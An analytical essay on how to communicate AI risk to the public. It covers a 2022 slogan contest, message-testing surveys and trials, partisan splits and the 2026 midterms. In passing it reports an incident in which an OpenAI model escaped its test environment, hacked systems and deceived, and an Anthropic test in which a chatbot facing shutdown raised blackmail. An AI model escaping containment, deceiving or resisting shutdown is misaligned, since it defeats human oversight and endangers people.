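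Some entries were the kind Karnofsky later warned about. One entrant wrote that AI promises "the power of the Gods" but may be a curse without their wisdom, and an ambitious minister might hear mainly the part about power. Another submitted Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that an AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of atoms it can use for something else. That line is less likely to make readers want to race to build AI, because the danger it describes also applies to whoever builds it.

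The numbers in the entries also needed checking. One entrant wrote that experts on average put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at 10–20%, with a question mark after the figure. Another cited crowd forecasts of about 2.5%. Both could be right, since experts and crowds may disagree, but a politician who saw only the first figure would think the danger much greater than one who saw only the second.

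The announcement also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where a reader complained that the competition paid people to make arguments convincing rather than true, and that it offered no money for arguments that AI risk is small. The forum's moderators then took the announcement off the front page, which they reserve for posts that try to explain rather than persuade. The complaint about truth was a little unfair, because the rules did require sound arguments, but the reader was right that the contest was one-sided.

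Defenders replied that the contest was meant to spread a conclusion, not to reach one, and that every movement has people who write slogans. Someone answered that this excuse would cover almost anything movements do, including driving out dissidents. Another reader suggested prizes for the best arguments on both sides, and a critic asked why anyone would pay to equip their opponents. The person who first complained thought the contest might still be worthwhile and suggested rewarding quick, memorable communication instead of persuasion. An entrant would then win by making a true point easy to remember, which seems a real improvement.

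The results appeared in August 2022 in the Center for AI Safety's *$20K in bounties for AI safety public materials*. The contest received more than 800 entries, and the organisers selected and fact-checked about a tenth of them for publication with help from 29 volunteers. They warned that outreach carries risks and asked anyone who planned to use the arguments in public to consider contacting them first. They also offered another $20,000 for longer explanations, which would mostly take up to half an hour to read or watch. This money paid for something closer to what Karnofsky wants, but it was not a concession to the critics, because the organisers had planned a contest for longer work from the beginning.

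### Reach, time and silence

One reply to Karnofsky is that full explanation reaches few people. A thousand volunteers who each explained AI risk to two new people every week would reach 104,000 people a year, and would need about 480 years to reach all the voters in a country with 50 million. Articles and videos reach far more people, but many readers and viewers will not finish them or will remember only a phrase.

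Karnofsky's own essay shows that a reader can come away from a long explanation with something like two slogans. One critic complained that it relied on five or ten other posts and found only two messages in it: compare AI with Skynet, the hostile system in the *Terminator* films, and remember that AI which looks safe might not be. Karnofsky answered that his argument needed a lot of background and that he had put short summaries in the text.

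Explanation is more practical with lawmakers, as ControlAI's briefings show. But Karnofsky thinks the competition frame is strongest in government, so the people campaigners can most easily brief at length may also be the hardest to persuade. A little evidence suggests that long exposure helps. *Intelligence Rising* is a game in which players act out a race to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that the researchers who run the game have become more accepting of a Chinese victory over the years, especially with an agreement that protects the autonomy of Western states. They still prefer Western values, but they consider losing a race far better than a global catastrophe. However, they are specialists who chose this work, and most officials will never spend years on it.

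Others reply that time may be short. One defender of the competition argued that if saving the world requires persuasion, campaigners should set aside their scruples about one-liners. Someone who expects a catastrophe within three years can't wait for the public to master the subject. But a short deadline also leaves less time to undo a mistake. If a careless warning persuaded a government to speed up its AI programme, campaigners might not get another chance to explain what they meant.

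The reply that has become stronger than any other since 2023 is that other people will talk about AI even if campaigners don't. Karnofsky worried about spreading the idea that AI is powerful, though he did not recommend silence. His worry made more sense when fewer people believed that idea. In a February 2026 survey cited by Swartz, 70% of voters expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Presidents and technology companies say daily that AI will decide which country leads the world. A campaigner who stays quiet no longer keeps anyone from hearing that AI is powerful, and leaves listeners to hear about it only as a competition between countries.

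She could instead use her one sentence to make the point that Karnofsky's friend missed, for example: "An AI that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it as much as its rivals." A listener who could only repeat that sentence would still not meet Karnofsky's standard, because he could not explain why anyone would lose control. She would need the longer explanation ready when he asked.

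## Which messages moved people in tests

Two large tests have compared messages about extinction with messages about other AI harms, and extinction ranked last in both. Jobs and children ranked highest in an American survey in October 2025, but in a British trial dated March 2026, environmental damage ranked highest and jobs much lower.

### Jobs and children in the American survey

The American test is the MaxDiff survey by Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation and two partner organisations. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages online with 1,063 people. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Five panel companies supplied the respondents. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

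Each of the 1,063 people answered 15 questions with four messages per question, which makes 63,780 showings, or about 3,500 for each message. One simple score for a message is the percentage of its showings in which people picked it as most compelling minus the percentage in which they picked it as least compelling. With 3,500 showings, the standard error of this score is between one and about two points on a scale from −100 to 100, depending on how consistently each person answered. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to have put a message at the wrong end of the list.

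The ranking of themes is less certain because each theme was tested with only three sentences. The sentence about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real scored so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health, while the other two on that theme averaged zero. Other sentences about extinction might also have scored differently, and the team that wrote the tested ones was arguing against extinction messages. The children's theme depended least on wording, since its three scores were the closest together.

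The failure of the therapist message fits poorly with Trippenbach and colleagues' recommendation to use vivid stories of harm. For messages about jobs and children, they found that plain statements of risk did better than vivid stories, appeals to consensus or appeals to what other people do. The theme mattered more than any of these techniques.

Older people with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children. People without children ranked the theme of children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while people aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality. Extinction came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds, so the abstract's claim that it was the worst theme "across all demographics" is too strong. If one respondent in ten was that young,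 the group saw each message only about 350 times, and its higher ranking of extinction could be due to chance.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better overall than messages about extinction, although both themes involve mass death. This is weak evidence against the theory that people reject extinction messages because they don't want to think about dying. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised the scores of the weapons messages.

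### What last place means

A message that finishes last may still move people, because MaxDiff scores are relative. Every answer gives one message a plus and another a minus, so some messages must score below zero even if the whole list is strong.

Suppose the best message would get 40% of people to sign a petition and the weakest 25%. If respondents judged the messages' effects perfectly, the weakest would lose every comparison and score −100, but it would still persuade one person in four to sign. Trippenbach and colleagues could have addressed this by also asking whether any of the four messages would make the respondent act. A randomised trial with a control group would be better still.

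Extinction messages evidently move some people. About 30,000 wrote to their elected representatives through ControlAI's campaign, but that number doesn't measure what share of the general public such messages move.

### The British trial

The Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, wanted to know which harms turn concern about AI into action. In ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, the Lab describes a randomised trial of 11 arguments with 3,467 participants. The arguments covered harms such as environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction caused by superintelligence.

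*Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, adds that the participants were British adults and that the Lab had registered its plan in advance. It also gives four scores from the Lab's index of willingness to act.

| Argument | Index score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harms | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

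A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab scored every argument relative to the best one. If so, the index, like a MaxDiff score, shows only how the arguments compare with each other, and even the environmental argument could have had a small effect. A score of 14 would not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act.

Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but this figure covers all the arguments together, and some participants would surely have signed without reading any of them. *UK Compass*, a December 2025 survey by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, found that 85% of British adults wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. To measure the arguments' effect, the Lab would need to compare signature rates between arguments and with a control group.

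The trial was also too small to rank the arguments precisely. If each participant read one argument, each argument had about 315 readers, and two arguments would have to differ by about 0.16 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. That is more than the whole effect of a typical vaccination message, which Tappin and Hewitt put at 0.10. The order in the middle of the table could easily change if the trial were repeated, though the environment and extinction arguments seem much less likely to swap places.

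According to the essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But the Lab assigned people to arguments, not emotions, so people already inclined to act may also have been quicker to get angry. If so, a campaign that made others angry would gain less than the finding suggests. Action was also associated with harms that are arriving now and with concern for others, especially those for whom people feel responsible. The essay therefore predicts that a message about children and AI companions would score higher than the 38 for relationships. The American survey is consistent with this prediction, but the trial did not test it.

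The essay also compares turnout. PauseAI's largest protest against extinction risk drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a local petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march, and the signers had a specific decision to influence. The London protest also may not have tested the extinction message alone, since Phil Hazelden complained that a PauseAI protest there that month felt like a general campaign against big technology companies.

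*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab's Manifund proposal to fund this kind of experiment, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the Lab's recent donors and says the Lab's founder worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. People with that experience might write a better argument about the environment than about superintelligence. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing a convenient analysis later, but it doesn't ensure that all 11 arguments are equally well written.

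### Why jobs led one test and not the other

There is only weak evidence for the obvious explanation, the participants' nationality. Britons worry a great deal about jobs. In a King's College London survey reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects and 57% expected widespread unemployment. Britain also doesn't seem an especially promising place for an environmental message. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), a set of slides for the American think tank ITIF, calls opposition to data centers "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment". The Social Change Lab's article says that the opposition is spreading abroad, but differences between the countries still suggest that an environmental message would do better in the United States.

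The two studies tested different lists of messages, which explains part of the conflict between their results. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test an environmental message. If they had, jobs might have come second instead of first. However, the Social Change Lab found that jobs ranked "much lower" than the environment, so removing the environmental argument from its list would probably not have put jobs at the top.

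The difference between the tasks seems more important. Respondents in the American survey picked the messages they found most compelling, and someone who already worries about losing her job will naturally pick a message about jobs. The British participants reported whether they were willing to act. Job loss is the harm people mention most often without prompting, as the Lab notes, but it was much less effective at making them willing to act.

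A likely reason is that participants in Seismic's focus groups rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Someone convinced by a warning about her job may therefore respond by taking a course. Familiarity may also matter, because most people already fear job losses but may not have heard about AI's use of energy and water. Neither test was designed to separate these reasons.

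The results may also reflect when the researchers collected them. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 Americans from 16 June to 19 July, found that opposition to local data centres had risen 12 points in four months, to 61%. Views of AI in general barely changed over the same period. Public First also found that support for data centres had fallen sharply since January, especially among Democrats. A repeat of the American survey of messages in summer 2026 would need to include an environmental message, which might do very well.

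News can change a ranking even faster. When outrage over fake sexual images made with Grok peaked, anger about child safety surged in the written answers to the Social Change Lab's study. A campaigner who tested messages only that week might have concluded that child safety was the most effective message.

AI as a whole is becoming more important to voters. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), produced with the climate coalition America Is All In, ranked it 30th of 40 issues facing the United States in March but found that it was rising faster than any other. That ranking also came from a MaxDiff exercise, whose relative scores suit this question because an issue's importance to voters is itself relative.

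A decisive test would put the same arguments to Americans and Britons at the same time and measure both what they find compelling and what they do. The Social Change Lab's proposal included parallel studies in the two countries, but according to *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, nobody has yet run a representative US trial of what moves people to act on AI. American campaigners can choose jobs based on the October survey, which measured what people found compelling rather than what they did, or the environment based on the trial, which tested British readers.

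### Catastrophe messages can still change minds

Messages about catastrophe do better when researchers measure concern. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes experiments in which researchers showed more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI. Accounts of future catastrophe made people more concerned about it, although present dangers such as job loss, bias and disinformation still worried them more. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* attributes the experiments to Hoes and Gilardi and adds that the participants were American and British.

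The experiments also tested the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from harms already under way. People who read about catastrophe did not become less concerned about immediate harms. The two issues therefore don't seem to automatically compete for public concern when a campaign raises both, though they may still compete for money or politicians' time.

These results are consistent with the two rankings. The British trial measured willingness to act, and a person can become more afraid of extinction without knowing what to do about it. Extinction messages appear to be better at persuading people than at mobilising them.

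Longer explanations may persuade better than slogans. In a preliminary test by Wilson, people spent about three minutes reading an article on superintelligence. It used an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a company and must hire an adult to run it but can't tell honest candidates from schemers. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were similarly more supportive of federal regulation. Only a comparison with people who read something else could show how much of the change came from the article.

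Warnings may already have changed some people's behaviour. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a 2026 Opinium poll in which almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of such warnings. Among people aged 18 to 34 it was around a third, which fits the finding that extinction messages did slightly better among young Americans. In the same poll, 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards exist, and 18% wanted development to stop altogether.

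People are poor judges of why their own habits change, so the poll is weak evidence that the warnings caused the drop. Using a chatbot less is also a private act that puts no direct pressure on legislators. Still, so many people would be unlikely to give this reason if talk of extinction simply made the public stop paying attention.

The trend in concern is unclear. The entrepreneur's essay cites a Seismic Foundation finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues report a steady figure of around 60%, based on several polls, including one by the Seismic Foundation. Differences in the questions could explain the gap. Until someone compares the wording, campaigners should not use either figure as proof that years of warnings have failed or succeeded.

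### When an incident replaced the experts

Conservatives in American focus groups found catastrophe more plausible after they heard about something that had already happened. The opinion research firm Engagious tested messages on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, and reported the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

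In the first round, Engagious's script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious then replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed real.

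The successful script went through four steps:

1. problems that people already see, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and lost privacy
2. the Hugging Face incident
3. future dangers, including people who use AI to cause catastrophes or control others, and AI that threatens humans by itself
4. specific measures for the government to take.

Other things besides the incident changed between the rounds. Engagious dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants had rejected because they didn't think it applied to them. Its replacement, the claim that AI is dehumanising, did much better, particularly with liberals. Engagious also added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Any of these changes might have helped. Engagious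 gives no dial scores or number of participants, so readers can't judge how large the improvement was. It also doesn't name a sponsor.

Both scripts began with present problems, so the groups also don't show that a campaign must begin with jobs and children. Someone would have to test the incident on its own to find out. The script was far longer than a slogan, and without the explanation, "An AI has already escaped and hacked another company" might sound like scaremongering again.

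It is unclear how much the messengers contributed to the weak response to Musk, Altman and Amodei. In Brodeur's online experiment on AI's energy use, messages about its drawbacks increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidies, and it made very little difference whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist.

The two results are compatible, because a scientist and a journalist can both seem like outsiders with no product to sell, whereas Musk, Altman and Amodei run the companies they are warning about. In Seismic's five-country survey, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Politics may matter too, since conservatives and liberals reacted differently to the same three names. But Engagious changed the evidence as well as the messenger when it replaced an appeal to authority with a description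 of an event. To isolate the messenger's effect, Engagious would have to give both groups the same account of the incident and change only who tells it.

Engagious did not predict this result. It expected a script that started with familiar harms to earn enough trust to introduce catastrophic ones, and admits that it did not foresee the need for a real example. Its guess about "dumber" was also wrong. The comparison with laypeople described earlier suggests that such mistakes are normal even among political professionals.

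A message that does well in a test may mobilise nobody in a real campaign. The Social Change Lab's proposal lists this as one way its project could fail.

### Naming a culprit and a remedy

British evidence suggests that people also respond to what a message says about blame and solutions. *UK Compass* used dial tests in which people rated the persuasiveness of five policy messages from 0 to 100. The survey had an effective sample of 2,774 adults after weighting, and five focus groups supplemented it. The best messages named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Messages about copyright protection, investment in infrastructure and safeguards for workers scored between 71 and 76.

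These scores are ratings that concern policies and don't measure changes of view, so they can't show whether to start with jobs, the environment or extinction. But they may help explain why extinction messages mobilise so few people. "AI could kill everyone" doesn't mention who is responsible or what the listener could demand. A campaigner could test a version that adds a company and a law, since neither ranking appears to include one.

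In the British test, hopeful messages that promised a good future without saying who would deliver it did well at first. Their appeal fell sharply once people thought them over, and they divided voters by party. A campaigner who looked only at the moment-by-moment dial ratings would have chosen a message that soon lost support.

American focus groups were less receptive to optimism from the start. When Engagious played them an opposing script about the benefits of AI, they did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an endlessly patient tutor for children. The technology industry might write a better script, but testing the other side's message is still good practice because voters will hear both.

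In *UK Compass*, the only frame that united supporters of the Greens and of Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, was that regulation should rein in the power of technology billionaires. Most Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative. This supports Alex McCoy's idea that anger at billionaires can unite separate groups. In the United States, Blue Rose Research found that 64% of people, and more than two-thirds of swing voters, thought the country was rigged for the elite.

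Yet messages about inequality did poorly in the American MaxDiff survey, probably because the two tests compared different things. The British respondents chose between two reasons for regulating AI, so a campaign against billionaires only had to beat one that favoured business. The Americans compared inequality with threats to their jobs and to children. The messages may also have differed in the feature that *UK Compass* found most important, since "billionaires" names the people to blame, while inequality is a condition.

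### What held in every group

No test shows that extinction comes last in every group. Young Americans placed it fourth of six, and the published accounts of the British trial give no separate results by age, sex or party. There is better evidence that messages about jobs and children appeal broadly, since Trippenbach and colleagues write that concrete messages did better in all demographic groups. But they also report that people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, so the order varied between groups. The small variance they found for the children's theme was between its three messages, not between groups of people.

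Specific safeguards had the most consistent support. All four kinds of focus group in the Engagious tests supported six measures:

- government tests of AI systems for risks
- a duty for laboratories to report worrying incidents
- a way to switch AI off in a crisis
- stricter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does not act
- more say for citizens over data centres.

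Participants supported these measures in the first round whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that wants only these measures may therefore not need to convince everyone that AI could kill them. But conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. Some conservative men feared that the United States would restrict itself while China did not, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement.

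The King's College London survey found similarly broad support for two policies on jobs: retraining guaranteed by the government, and a tax on companies that replace workers with AI. More than half of each group surveyed (the public, workers, employers and university students) supported each of these policies. In *UK Compass*, 79% of ethnic minority respondents and 86% of White British respondents wanted strong regulation, although the ethnic minority respondents were much more excited about AI.

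People already held most of these views before anyone tried to persuade them. A message reportedly changed minds on both the left and the right in only one test, the second round of the Engagious groups. That is little evidence, and no numbers from it have been published.

Broad support across age, sex and party can also hide divisions. *UK Compass* sorted people into six "mindsets" according to how worried or excited they were about AI, whom they expected to benefit and whether they thought change was too fast. These mindsets predicted how people responded to messages better than any single demographic trait. A message could therefore score equally well with men and women while dividing each sex in the same way. Engagious partly avoided this problem by recruiting people according to their politics, but it tested only conservatives and liberals, and a campaign may depend on voters who call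 themselves neither.

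## What heavy promotion can do to a message and its cause

In a test, a few thousand people see a message, usually once, but a well-funded campaign repeats it to millions for months, while politicians, journalists and opponents use it for their own purposes. Some harms appear only at that scale. Critics of AI campaigns have raised at least six dangers besides encouraging a race and hiding disagreement behind vague words.

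### One party takes over the message

Voters take cues from their party. If Democrats campaign on a warning about AI, a Republican may reject it as an attack from the other side, even though she would have agreed with the same words from a neighbour. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay on the divisions among people who work on AI, says that when opinions sort into two camps there are fewer "surprising validators", people who help each side understand the other. It cites climate change and COVID-19 as cases where division weakened a society's response to a danger.

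There was little sign of this in October 2025, when the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate 16 possible concerns about AI from 0 to 4. Travis M., in *Study Report*, found that political alignment did not predict a person's average rating. A dozen traits, including age, income and politics, together explained only 8% of the variation in those averages. More conservative participants were slightly less worried about inequality and about bias and discrimination, but did not differ on the other 14 concerns. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reports that a Pew poll published the next month found that nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI.

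The analysis found no significant effect, but it could have missed a real one because it included three overlapping measures of politics (general, fiscal and social), which makes it harder for any one of them to reach significance. But the separate results for each concern suggest that any real difference was small. A bigger limitation is that the 16 concerns did not include data centres or AI's effects on the environment, and data centres soon became a theme of Democratic campaigns.

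A year later, in October 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation of AI. The wider partisan gap may reflect a different question rather than a change in opinion, because Clearer Thinking asked about worry and Reuters/Ipsos asked about regulation, which many Republicans dislike whatever the subject. Questions about danger still produced small gaps in 2026. Common Dreams (2026) reports a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, in which between 54% and 60% of Republicans agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival, at most six points below the figure for all voters in the same state. One of the survey's two sponsors, Guardrails Action, campaigns for strong AI rules and had reason to welcome this result.

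Party differences over data centres are larger. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed building data centres nearby. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats in the congressional elections, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics.

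Those elections, on 3 November, went well for Democrats. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents. Representative Greg Casar then said that the new Democratic majority in the House must protect Americans from "AI billionaires". According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, but they mostly voted Republican anyway. The opposition helped only the Democrats, although voters in both parties shared it.

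Voters did not clearly favour either party on AI as a whole. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle it. Two weeks later, the summary of Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported that independents sided with Democrats on AI and that 71% of respondents preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails. Some Republicans have also moved towards regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives the example of Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida. Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light regulation, spent over $2 million on advertisements for him, but he endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

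None of this shows that campaigners caused the party gap, and Donald Trump's support for the industry may have contributed more to it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reports a CNBC poll in which about 55% of his MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. In the September poll for Politico, 44% of people on the right had supported a pause. The questions differed, but Trump's closest followers seem to agree with him more than other conservatives do.

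The danger is practical because an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out. Support from 61% of Republicans is a good starting point, but campaigners could lose some of it if the demand comes to sound like a Democratic slogan.

### Extinction crowds out other worries

Attention and money are limited, so talk of a future catastrophe could draw both away from people whom AI already harms. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes how, by 2023, researchers on bias and discrimination felt that talk of extinction had "hijacked" the conversation and was distracting regulators, academics and funders. Many people who fear extinction dispute that their side gets more of the resources.

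Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the complaint in the experiments mentioned earlier, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of immediate harm or a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe did not reduce concern about immediate harms.

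The Clearer Thinking data are consistent with this. All 16 concerns were positively correlated with one another, averaging 0.48, so a person who worries about superintelligence probably also worries more than most about scams and job losses. Some of this correlation may only reflect people who give everything high ratings.

The experiments can't rule out that attention to one danger crowds out others in institutions. A participant can rate two dangers as very worrying, but a legislature has time for only a few bills and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as if they were human, accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals but treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. Reading a few headlines is also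 very different from being exposed to a campaign that lasts for years.

Some people who work on present harms say they have seen the effect in institutions. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, made a related complaint in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that the money going to rival AI camps has polarised the field and undermined policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Her view deserves some weight because she works on these policies, but she offers no measurement.

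The American elections suggest that present harms can still move voters after months of headlines about extinction. Voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to limit data centres, by The Conversation's count. More than half of those that passed were in Ohio, as Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out, so they are weaker evidence of a national mood than the total implies. Politicians can also combine the two subjects. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, quoted by NDTV Profit, used the danger of extinction to strengthen a complaint about the rich, saying that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own AI risks human extinction.

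### Repetition makes errors feel true

People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen or heard it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. They usually explain it by saying that a familiar statement takes less effort to understand, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) first showed the effect in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*. Students judged 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, with 20 of the statements repeated every time. The students became more confident that the repeated statements were true, even when the statements were false. Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found the effect even for claims that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that the pleated skirt worn by Scots is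 called a sari.

In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. People believed the statements more with each repetition, but the second encounter produced the largest increase and each later one added less. A campaigner who corrects an error early therefore can't assume it was harmless, since most of the damage may come from the first few times people see it.

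These experiments mostly used trivia, which few people have strong opinions about. Someone who has thought hard about AI, or who distrusts the campaigner, may resist a forecast of extinction however often they hear it. Repetition also makes true statements more believable, so the effect doesn't rule out promoting a message, but it is a reason to check the message first.

People who make videos are under pressure to choose alarming titles. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, told an audience of creators about his video on an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmail. The video flopped at first. Then, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. Many more people see a title than watch the video,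 and some of them will wrongly conclude that a chatbot has tried to kill somebody in real life. If more alarming titles usually get more views, other creators will write similar ones, and people will keep getting the same false impression.

Opponents of a message can spread it too. An opinion piece in PJ Media (2026) dismisses fears of extinction. It cites September's Politico poll as showing that 63% of Americans think AI has the potential to "destroy humanity", without mentioning that many of them saw only a moderate risk. Many readers will remember 63% and the word "destroy", although the writer wanted them to stop worrying.

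### Warnings seem not to come true

A warning that seems to have been false can make people ignore the next one. The best evidence comes from tornado warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms. They estimated that a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. The likely reason is that residents had learned not to take shelter.

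In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied the same problem in the laboratory. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a system that sometimes recommended salt when no frost came. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of frost did more to improve their decisions and get them to follow the advice.

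False alarms could be a smaller or larger problem for AI warnings than for tornado warnings. A tornado warning is proved right or wrong within hours, while the 2023 statement on extinction and the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book set no date, so neither can be proved wrong soon. But listeners may assume a date. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Companies have since trained far more powerful systems, and humanity has survived. A sceptic can easily present the letter as a false alarm, even though it was a request and not a forecast.

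Even if a message succeeded and a government required a test that stopped a dangerous model, the public might never see any danger and might therefore conclude that the test had been unnecessary.

Opponents of regulation already use past warnings in this way. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that in 2024 the World Economic Forum called AI-powered misinformation the world's greatest short-term threat. Cato argues that the feared disruption did not happen in the 2024 or 2026 American elections, and that nobody should panic or ask the government to decide what is true.

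However, the public doesn't seem to have stopped worrying. In October 2025, almost a year after the 2024 election, misinformation ranked first among the 16 concerns in the Clearer Thinking study. People may have seen enough fake videos to stay worried without a disrupted election, or most may never have heard the forecast that apparently failed. By election day in 2026, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll cited by NDTV Profit. Nobody has measured how individuals react when a prediction they believed about AI turns out to be wrong.

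### Hearers suspect the motive

Listeners discount a claim when they think the speaker profits from it, and many people could profit from alarm about AI. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* argues that talk of existential risk helps technology companies to shape regulation in their favour, recruit staff and attract investment, because it makes their technology seem powerful. News organisations also gain readers from such talk. The essay concludes that academics and charities can promote corporate interests without meaning to.

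PJ Media states this suspicion more crudely. It calls the public's fear a "moral panic", meaning alarm out of proportion to the real danger, and compares it to the Salem witch trials. It accuses Elon Musk of wanting rules that would hold back his competitors. It also mocks the heads of AI companies for attacking their own products and suggests that business schools should teach the case as an example of how not to sell something. These two criticisms don't fit together well, because a speaker would have little financial reason to give warnings that ruin his own sales unless he expected new laws to hurt his rivals more.

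The essay's evidence for a sudden panic is also poor. It cites a December 2025 poll in which Americans split roughly equally over data centres, and the September 2026 Politico poll about the destruction of humanity. Because the polls covered different subjects, comparing them can't show how opinion on either one changed. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it has a bad motive, though listeners rarely have time to check the claim separately from the speaker.

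Distrust of the speakers seems widespread. In the Engagious focus groups, warnings from company heads did not move conservatives. In the survey reported by Common Dreams, about 85% of likely voters in the three states were concerned about AI companies and executives spending to influence the elections. About three-quarters of the likely voters, and about three in five of the Republicans among them, said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by political groups that AI companies or their executives back.

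That description fits campaigners for regulation as well as their opponents. Public First, an American funding group unrelated to the London polling firm of that name, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million on the elections, with money from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many were in safe seats. Many voters also may not have known who paid for an advertisement, so we can't tell from the results whether suspicion lost either side votes.

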